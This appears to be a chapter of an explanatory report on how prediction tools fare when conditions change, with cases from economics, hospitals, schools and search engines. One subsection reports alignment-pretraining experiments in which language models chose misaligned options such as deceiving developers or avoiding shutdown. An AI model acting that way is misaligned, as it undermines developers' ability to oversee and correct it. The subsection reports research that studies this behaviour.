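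The robust version would not have given advance warning of the recession. The test was also retrospective. A forecaster in 2008 would have had only early, less accurate estimates of output, and a robust rule carries the errors in those estimates directly into the next forecast.

Unemployment was much easier to forecast in the same recession. It rose from 5.5% to about 8%, and ordinary models forecast it well. Making them robust did not improve the forecasts. Because output fell so much, a model that relied on the earlier relation between output growth and unemployment would have predicted a much larger rise. Large cuts in interest rates may have helped offset the recession's effect on jobs. A crisis can therefore shift some series and leave others within their usual range.

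### The inflation surge of 2021–2023

Inflation forecasts were far too low when economies reopened after the pandemic. In December 2020, the median projection of US Federal Reserve officials for inflation in 2021 was 1.8%. Actual inflation was more than 5%. In November 2021, the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5% the following April. In February 2022, it raised this figure to about 7.25%. Inflation reached 9% that April and 11.1% in October.

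Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began a few weeks after the Bank's February forecast, explains part of the error. It drove up energy prices, as the oil crisis did in the 1970s, and such shocks can't be predicted with an inflation model alone. But the invasion doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for 2021, when supply shortages and strong demand had already pushed US inflation above 5%. The risk was foreseeable, since the economist Lawrence Summers and others had warned in early 2021 that US government spending could overheat the economy. However, a few correct warnings don't show that anyone could reliably predict the size or timing of the surge.

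In 2024, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's request. He concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable in the circumstances, and noted that other forecasters had made similar ones. Forecasters would make similar errors if nobody could have foreseen the shift, but also if they relied on models with the same weaknesses. Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

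Some of the Bank's forecasts were too high rather than too low. In August 2022, it predicted that inflation would exceed 13% by the end of the year. Inflation peaked at 11.1%, partly because the government limited household energy bills after the Bank made this forecast.

The surge was therefore only partly predictable. The date and scale of the war's effect on energy prices were very hard to predict. Once wholesale gas prices had risen, however, higher household bills were predictable, because the British regulator sets its price cap with a formula that includes wholesale costs. How long inflation would last was harder to judge, since it also depended on how workers, companies and governments responded.

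## Case reports: deployed prediction tools after conditions changed

Unlike forecast hubs and central banks, most companies and hospitals do not publish their forecasts, so outsiders learn how accurate their prediction tools are only when somebody publishes a case report. If a report shows that a tool predicted poorly, the process it was predicting may have shifted, someone may have changed how the inputs or outcomes are measured, or the tool may never have worked as well as its makers claimed.

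### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC publishes that share too, but usually with a delay of about two weeks. In February 2013, Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Google's estimates had already been more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

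A simple model that used only the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google's search-based model. Combining the two sources lowered the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information. Google's errors were also predictable, since each week's error resembled the last. Regularly correcting the model against the CDC's figures would have removed much of the error.

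Some of the model's weakness came from how it was built. Google's engineers had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. Some terms matched only because they also peaked in winter, such as those about high school basketball, which the engineers removed by hand. The original model completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it that year. Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the later errors, because chance matches would probably have made the estimates too low about as often as too high.

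Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the overestimates than the most common explanation, that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu. The overestimates lasted for two years, and the revised model had handled earlier media panics. In June 2011, Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, which could lead someone who asked about flu to look up treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as fever now returned possible diagnoses. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the model's errors. The timing fits the 2011 change better, because the long run of overestimates began two months after it and six months before the 2012 announcement. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not confirm the cause.

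If this explanation is right, the same amount of illness produced more searches. The relationship between searches and illness changed, which is a conditional shift for the model.

Google changed the model again in October 2013, but Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) titled their evaluation of the following winter *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, they stress that these problems are not inherent to big data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

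### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

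Researchers usually judge such models by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC measures only *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients by risk, so a model can have a high AUROC even if its stated probabilities are badly calibrated.

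Epic advertised an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, but in 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model triggered alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that if clinicians had responded to every high score by looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

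Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives. It would, but it would not raise the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The definition of sepsis matters more. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis began.

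In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, changing only which predictions they counted, and showed how much the timing of predictions affects the score.

| Predictions that counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
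| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows describe the same model at the same hospital over the same period, so distribution shift cannot explain the differences. Some decline is unavoidable because fewer test results are available early in a stay. But the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering antibiotics. This form of leakage can make a model look accurate even when clinicians learn little new from it.

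Differences between hospitals probably contributed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. There is little evidence that the model declined over time, since the Michigan validation began in the year the model was released. The case mainly shows that the tool never worked as well as its advertised score suggested.

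Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Much of the apparent improvement since 2021 comes from including emergency visits, because many of those patients go home the same day and are easy to rank as low risk. The original version's AUROCs on the new data were 0.65 to 0.84, so the second version improved on it by less than a comparison with the 2021 result suggests. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, hospitals would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still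 used the original version.

A separate test of the second version kept its scores hidden from clinicians, so alerts could not affect the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores under three standard definitions of sepsis. A hospital that switched definitions could therefore mistake the resulting change in AUROC for a decline or an improvement in the model. Weekly scores showed no drift, but the test lasted less than six months.

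### Four models that nobody changed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems at a large healthcare organization, followed for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. The table gives results from validation, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| What the system predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
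|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A *calibration slope* of 1 means that differences in predicted risk are the right size, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, if the model predicts ten times the odds for one patient as for another, their actual odds differ by a factor of only about five. For the first two systems, the slope fell clearly in the first six months while the AUROC barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

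Hospitals tend to deploy models that did well in validation, sometimes partly by luck, so a small initial drop in performance is no surprise, but luck does not explain why all four systems kept declining. Outcome rates hardly changed, and changes in patient demographics were only weakly related to calibration. Missing and late inputs were much more strongly related to it. For instance, laboratory results were more often still pending when the first two systems made their predictions. This suggests that the measurements had changed more than the patients had.

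However, missing data and poor calibration could both have increased for some other reason. The study has one author, covers one organization and does not identify the systems. It also excluded systems that staff had retrained, which may have declined faster or had more attentive owners.

### What monitoring can detect

The simplest monitors compare the inputs with the training data. One common measure is the *population stability index*, or PSI. If a category made up a share $p_i$ of the training data and now makes up $q_i$,

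$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Analysts usually treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.25 as a large shift. If the share of breathless patients rises from 20% to 45%, the PSI is about 0.30.

Such tests can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the forecasts. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from the next six years. The PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, including at least seven of the eight quarters before 2020. But the model's performance deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022. The hospital could not have used this alarm to decide when to act, because it would have been on almost continuously since 2018.

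Significance tests have a similar problem with large samples. With 100,000 patients in each period and a standard deviation of 20 years, a rise of 0.2 years in the average age is statistically significant, though it would hardly affect most forecasts. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on single inputs are independent of the model's performance. These tests also miss cases where the inputs look the same but lead to different outcomes.

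Checking forecasts against outcomes avoids both problems, but outcomes take time to arrive. For Kopanitsa's systems, the shortest delay was one to three days, for intensive care transfers, and the longest was up to eight weeks, for outpatient diagnoses. Missing inputs are visible immediately, so they are a useful early warning even if they don't prove that the forecasts have become worse.

Outcome-based scores can also mislead when the base rate of the event changes. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model whose area under the precision-recall curve was 0.881 in the first month of testing but 0.777 over the full year. This score depends on how common denials are, and the share of claims denied was 45% in the first month but 33% over the full year. The AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate, fell by only 0.035.

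In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) monitor disagreement between predictive models to try to identify harmful shifts before outcomes arrive. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts and prove how much data the method needs to detect harmful ones. Without outcomes, no method can detect every harmful change, because after a conditional shift, models trained on the old data may still agree with each other and all be wrong.

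*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national US sample in which only 58.1% of hospitals checked their tools after implementation in 2024.

### When a detector can learn to recognize new cases

Another safeguard is to flag individual out-of-distribution cases and withhold the forecast for them. The difficulty is that the detector must learn from familiar cases alone. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study when this is possible. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of future cases comes from a new distribution. The detector's error rate is

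$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of familiar cases that it flags and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of new cases that it misses. Detection is *learnable* if, with enough familiar cases, the detector can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate.

If familiar and new cases can look identical, no detector can avoid errors entirely. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and new cases never overlap. Any finite set of past cases leaves gaps, and a gap could contain either familiar cases that haven't come up yet or new ones. The past cases alone don't determine which, so the detector needs a further assumption about the data.

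| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and new cases never overlap | Not in general |
| They are always more than a known distance apart | Yes |
| They never overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar cases fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | Not with two or more inputs, unless the familiar cases also have a density |

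In the second and third rows, a forecaster can calculate in advance how many cases are enough, provided the familiar cases also lie within a region of known maximum size. In the last row, no fixed number of cases is enough for every possible distribution, even with the density assumption.

Suppose temperature is the hospital's only input, and new conditions always differ from familiar ones by more than 2°C. The detector can then accept any day within 2°C of a past day and flag the rest. If the hottest day on record was 34°C, it accepts 35.5°C and flags 38°C. But if people start to respond differently at 35°C, the detector accepts days between 35°C and 36°C that it should flag.

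Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors of unfamiliar inputs often work in practice because real data have convenient properties. But even a perfect detector only identifies unfamiliar inputs, and the forecast for such an input may still be good. In a cyclone experiment, FourCastNet could forecast some storms stronger than any in its training data for the same ocean.

### What retraining fixes

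Retraining works well when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and enough new outcomes are available. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth. When each patient arrived, the model estimated their chance of admission, and the researchers added up these chances to forecast the number of beds needed.

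Without retraining, the average error rose from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 emergency patients a day. With weekly retraining, it fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly over the whole simulation, while yearly retraining was clearly worse. The unretrained model's AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, so here too most of the added error came from worse calibration.

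Retraining was less successful in the simulation at the other Australian hospital. It reduced the average error from 7.4 beds to between 4.0 and 4.5, with no significant difference between quarterly and half-yearly schedules. But the retrained models' bed errors still grew over the six years, even as their AUROC improved. Each update used all the data since 2016, which limited the influence of recent changes, so training only on more recent data might have helped.

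Retraining on any schedule can't help until outcomes from after the shift arrive, and it can't correct a badly chosen target. If Epic had refitted its original model to the same billing codes and antibiotic orders, the new version could have had the same flaw. When laboratory results start arriving late, a retrained model can learn to rely on them less, but fixing the delay would restore the lost information. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore recommends finding the cause of a decline before deciding whether to retrain. A tool's own alerts can also change the treatments and diagnoses later used to retrain it.

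### How often do deployed tools fail?

Case reports can't show how often deployed prediction tools fail after conditions change, because failures may be more likely to be published than successes. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use one prediction tool, and 100 of the tools fail. If half of the failures are published but only 2% of the successes are, readers will see 50 failures and 18 successes. Failures will make up almost three quarters of the published cases, although only 10% of the tools failed.

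Some published reports do describe tools whose performance held steady. The review of hospital AI describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 for 19 weeks. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports stable performance in live use through September 2025, eight months past the planned end of its evaluation, though the extension was informal. Developers also have reasons to publish good results, so publication bias can favor successes as well as failures.

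Even a large collection of tests doesn't show how often deployed tools fail if the tests weren't sampled from those tools. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis in which performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, and warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to list the tools in use before knowing how well any of them worked, then evaluate every one on a fixed date.

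## Field evidence: predictions that alter outcomes

When people act on a prediction, its accuracy no longer shows whether it was right or useful. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication, and 40 of them would have it without treatment. Doctors respond by treating all 100, which halves the risk, so only 20 have the complication. Compared with these outcomes, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. Its correct prediction also gets a worse average Brier score (0.20) than a prediction of 20% would have (0.16). But the data would look the same if the true risk had been 20% and the treatment had done nothing.

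Retraining a model on outcomes that treatment has changed can harm patients. If a complication affects 40% of untreated patients and 20% of treated ones, a model retrained on treated patients predicts a 20% risk for similar patients. Doctors who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30% then leave the next 100 untreated, and 40 have the complication. The next update raises the prediction to 40% again and treatment resumes, so every second group of 100 has 20 avoidable complications. As with an epidemic forecast that officials use to decide whether to impose distancing, the model can be right only if it forecasts the outcome of each option separately.

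### Feedback loops in intensive care

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe both this problem and its opposite in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure never drops, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Models that prompt the most effective treatments may appear the least accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because a drop in accuracy is more likely to be a sign of success when clinicians usually follow them.

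In their opposite example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore doesn't offer ECMO to such patients, they die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for them. If ECMO improved enough to save many of them, the hospital's records would not show it, because the hospital no longer uses ECMO on these patients.

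A similar loop can arise without a computer model. When doctors predict that a comatose patient won't recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction comes true. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, calls the prediction *transformative* if it changed the outcome and *operative* if it changed only how the outcome came about. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients, 10 of whom would have recovered. The test used to make the predictions then has a perfect record, just as it would if none of the patients could have recovered. Doctors therefore see no errors that would prompt them to re-examine the test.

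These are hypothetical cases, so they show how the loops work but not how common they are.

### When harm improves the score

A model can also harm patients while its ability to rank them by risk improves. In the main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), a medical center wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

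Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumor, with these survival rates:

| Tumor | Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survival under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

Out of 100 patients, 55 used to survive for six months and now 45 do. The model's AUROC still rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the difference between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model had improved.

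Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC implies in a simple setting where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Introducing the model then changes treatment for only one of the two groups, so researchers can tell from the change in AUROC whether that group did better or worse.

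| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

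The last row covers many warning tools. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could change how we interpret low scores such as the one for Epic's original sepsis model. In their simulations, the AUROC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

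The study used no patient data, and real doctors have rarely treated everyone alike. An outside change, such as a new drug, could also move the AUROC. The researchers therefore recommend the table only to check for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without a proper test. They also point out that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance, which can't rule out this kind of harm.

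### Calibrated before and after

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But a model also looks miscalibrated when its warnings prevent complications, so the hospital still has to check whether patients did better or worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed the outcome it predicts. If 40% of the patients with a prediction of 40% had the event under the old treatment policy, and 40% still do under the new one, then either doctors treat these patients as they used to, or the change in treatment did not affect the event rate. The researchers conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

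That conclusion is too strong in one respect. If the center had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumors, their survival would have stayed at 70% and they would have avoided the side effects. The model would have remained calibrated for survival while improving care. The proof also treats all patients with the same feature as one group. In a real hospital, a prediction of 40% may cover many kinds of patients, and benefits to some could cancel out harm to others in the overall rate.

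### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time, and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. Ideally, a high-risk label would prompt the school to help the student graduate on time, making the prediction wrong.

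*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation outcomes were known, and reported an AUROC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

The predicted graduation probabilities were much too low. White students with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Non-white students who graduated at that rate had a predicted chance of about 60%, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have prioritized white students over non-white students at equal risk.

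Successful warnings would also make predictions look too pessimistic. To estimate how much the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and below the cutoffs between labels, a method called *regression discontinuity*. The system added about 3 percentage points to each student's predicted chance of graduating and labeled the student high risk if the result was below 78.5%. A student with a predicted chance of 75.4% was therefore high risk, while one with 75.6% was moderate risk. Such students are otherwise nearly identical, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label.

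| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The study would have needed about four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even the top of the interval is far too small to explain a gap of 45 points between predicted and actual graduation, unless help worked much better for students with very low scores. Most of the underprediction was therefore probably due to error in the model.

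The estimate also compares one label with another, not schools that have the system with schools that don't. Nobody can trace any effect to a particular kind of help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

### Would simpler targeting have worked?

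Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as cohort size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% with the lowest predicted chances of graduating under each model, the same share that the state's system labeled high risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

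The full model was therefore better at finding future dropouts, but this may not matter much for graduation rates. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If help raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, either model leads to about 360 more graduates per year. If help instead prevents a fixed share of dropouts, the gain would be about 22% larger for the full model's group, because 39% of its members would otherwise drop out, compared with 32% of the school-level group. However, students in the school-level group had better attendance and test scores, so they might have responded better to help.

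School-level targeting also allows other kinds of help, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Its main drawback is overlooking struggling students at successful schools. It works as well as it does because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of places such as New York City.

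### How far search rankings steer clicks

A search engine's ranking is partly a prediction of what the user wants, and it also affects what the user clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured that effect without help from the search companies. Their browser extension rearranged the results of each search at random before the user saw them. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google, by 85 people.

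Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%, a relative drop of about 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and displaying the box and any ads above the results led to 66% fewer clicks on it than on a page with neither change.

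In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. A company that judged its ranking by clicks could therefore justify almost any order of the top few results, much as a performatively stable model appears correct when tested on data it helped to create. However, Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension put them there, so the ranking reflected what people wanted as well as influencing what they clicked.

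The researchers did the experiment partly because of a European antitrust case, in which the European Commission fined Google for favoring its own shopping service. Their rough calculation for a rival shopping site assumes that 80% of its visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. If rearranging the results reduces clicks on a site in those positions by about 53%, Google could redirect $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.53$, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic.

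The researchers contacted the participants personally or by email, so other users may respond differently. Only about 600 of the searches were on Bing, where the effect appeared larger but was much less certain. The extension made only small changes, so the results don't show how far a search engine's operator could steer people if it tried.

### Predictions about AI in training data

Language models learn from text that includes many warnings and stories about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. Some AI safety researchers worry that this text could teach models to behave that way, making the predictions partly self-fulfilling.

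Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (word-pieces). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

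The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions. Each question described a scenario with two options, one of them *misaligned*, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

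| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad examples do harm. Adding documents about bad behavior raised misaligned choices by 6 points in the situations the documents covered, but not at all on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so chance variation between training runs could explain part of the 6-point difference. Filtering out negative portrayals of AI had a larger effect, but it also removed most general discussion of AI, so the improvement may not be due to removing the negative portrayals.

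The researchers then put all four models through the same *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prediction would produce. This may be because a model that has seen more bad behavior is easier to train out of it. The improvement may be fragile, since the online summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that further training on harmless data moved models' misalignment rates back toward their levels before post-training.

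Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a follow-up on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behavior, another on 230,000 about bad behavior, and a third on neither, then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about good and bad behavior did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the third. When tested as agents, all three had about the same average scores.

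One explanation is that documents of either kind make a model more aware of the issue. OpenAI added the documents only after the main stage of training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. But together, the two experiments give little support to the fear that warnings about AI will make deployed models misbehave. They show that text about AI can change a model's answers to questions that closely resemble the text.

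### Recovering the effect of a prediction

Tice and colleagues could compare models trained with and without the extra documents because they controlled the training. A hospital or school usually has only records of what happened after people saw the predictions, which may not be enough to determine how the predictions affected outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a typical model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so nobody can observe what happens when people with the same inputs receive different predictions.

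Suppose a model announces a risk $p$ that always equals $x$, a measure of how ill the patient is, and the event happens at a rate of $0.8x$. Two formulas fit these records equally well:

$$\text{rate} = 0.8x \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{rate} = x - 0.2p$$

The prediction has no effect under the first formula, while under the second, a higher announced risk leads doctors to do more, which lowers the event rate. If a new model announced half the old risk, a patient with $x = 50\%$ would have a 40% chance of the event under the first formula and 45% under the second. The hospital could never determine which to expect by collecting more records from the old model.

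**Randomizing what people see** solves this by breaking the link between $p$ and $x$. The hospital could add 10 points to the announced risk for half of its patients, chosen at random, and subtract 10 points for the rest. Under the second formula, the event would then be 4 points less common in the first half. If the event rate is about 40%, the hospital would need about 4,700 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A greater drawback is that doctors would be making decisions with numbers the hospital had deliberately altered. Even on a search engine, where a mistake matters much less, users will accept only limited changes. In the browser study, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small partly because the European Commission had stopped its own experiment on Bing after a week, when the altered results became too poor to continue.

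Threshold comparisons are easier to use because the institution doesn't have to change anything. But it has to record the scores and labels that people saw, and similar people on either side of the cutoff must get different treatment. The method also uses little of the data. The main Wisconsin comparison relied on fewer than 1% of the students in the study. The estimates apply to students near the cutoff and may not hold for those at the highest risk, who matter most to a school.

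Comparison with a **holdout group** that doesn't get a tool shows whether people do better when the tool is available. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomized trials, which give the tool to some caregivers at random. Randomizing patients instead could bias the comparison, because a caregiver who learns from the predictions for some patients may treat the others differently. Randomizing caregivers requires more patients, however, because patients of the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 50 patients per caregiver and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, a trial needs about twice as many patients as it would if the outcomes were independent.

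In 2014, the US Department of Education started a trial of a dropout warning system with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, as Perdomo and colleagues recount. About half of the schools, chosen at random, introduced the system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absenteeism but no measurable improvement in suspensions or low grades. Many had struggled to put the system into practice, and a year was too short to measure its effect on graduation.

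Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive, sometimes unethical, and can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed enough to make the model outdated. One alternative is to train models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. These models can learn from existing records, but only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a treatment mostly to sicker patients and the records don't show how sick each patient was, the treatment will look worse than it is.

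A hospital could also keep a small holdout group permanently to help distinguish the effects of its predictions from changes with outside causes. In the example at the start of this section, 40% of the holdout group would have the complication, compared with 20% of the other patients. If the rates fell to 30% and 15% the next year, the hospital would know that an outside cause had lowered the risk by a quarter and that the treatment still halved it. If both rates were 40%, either the treatment had stopped working or doctors had stopped acting on the predictions. At the original rates, the holdout group would have 20 preventable complications for every 100 patients, which would be hard to justify once the hospital is confident that the tool works.
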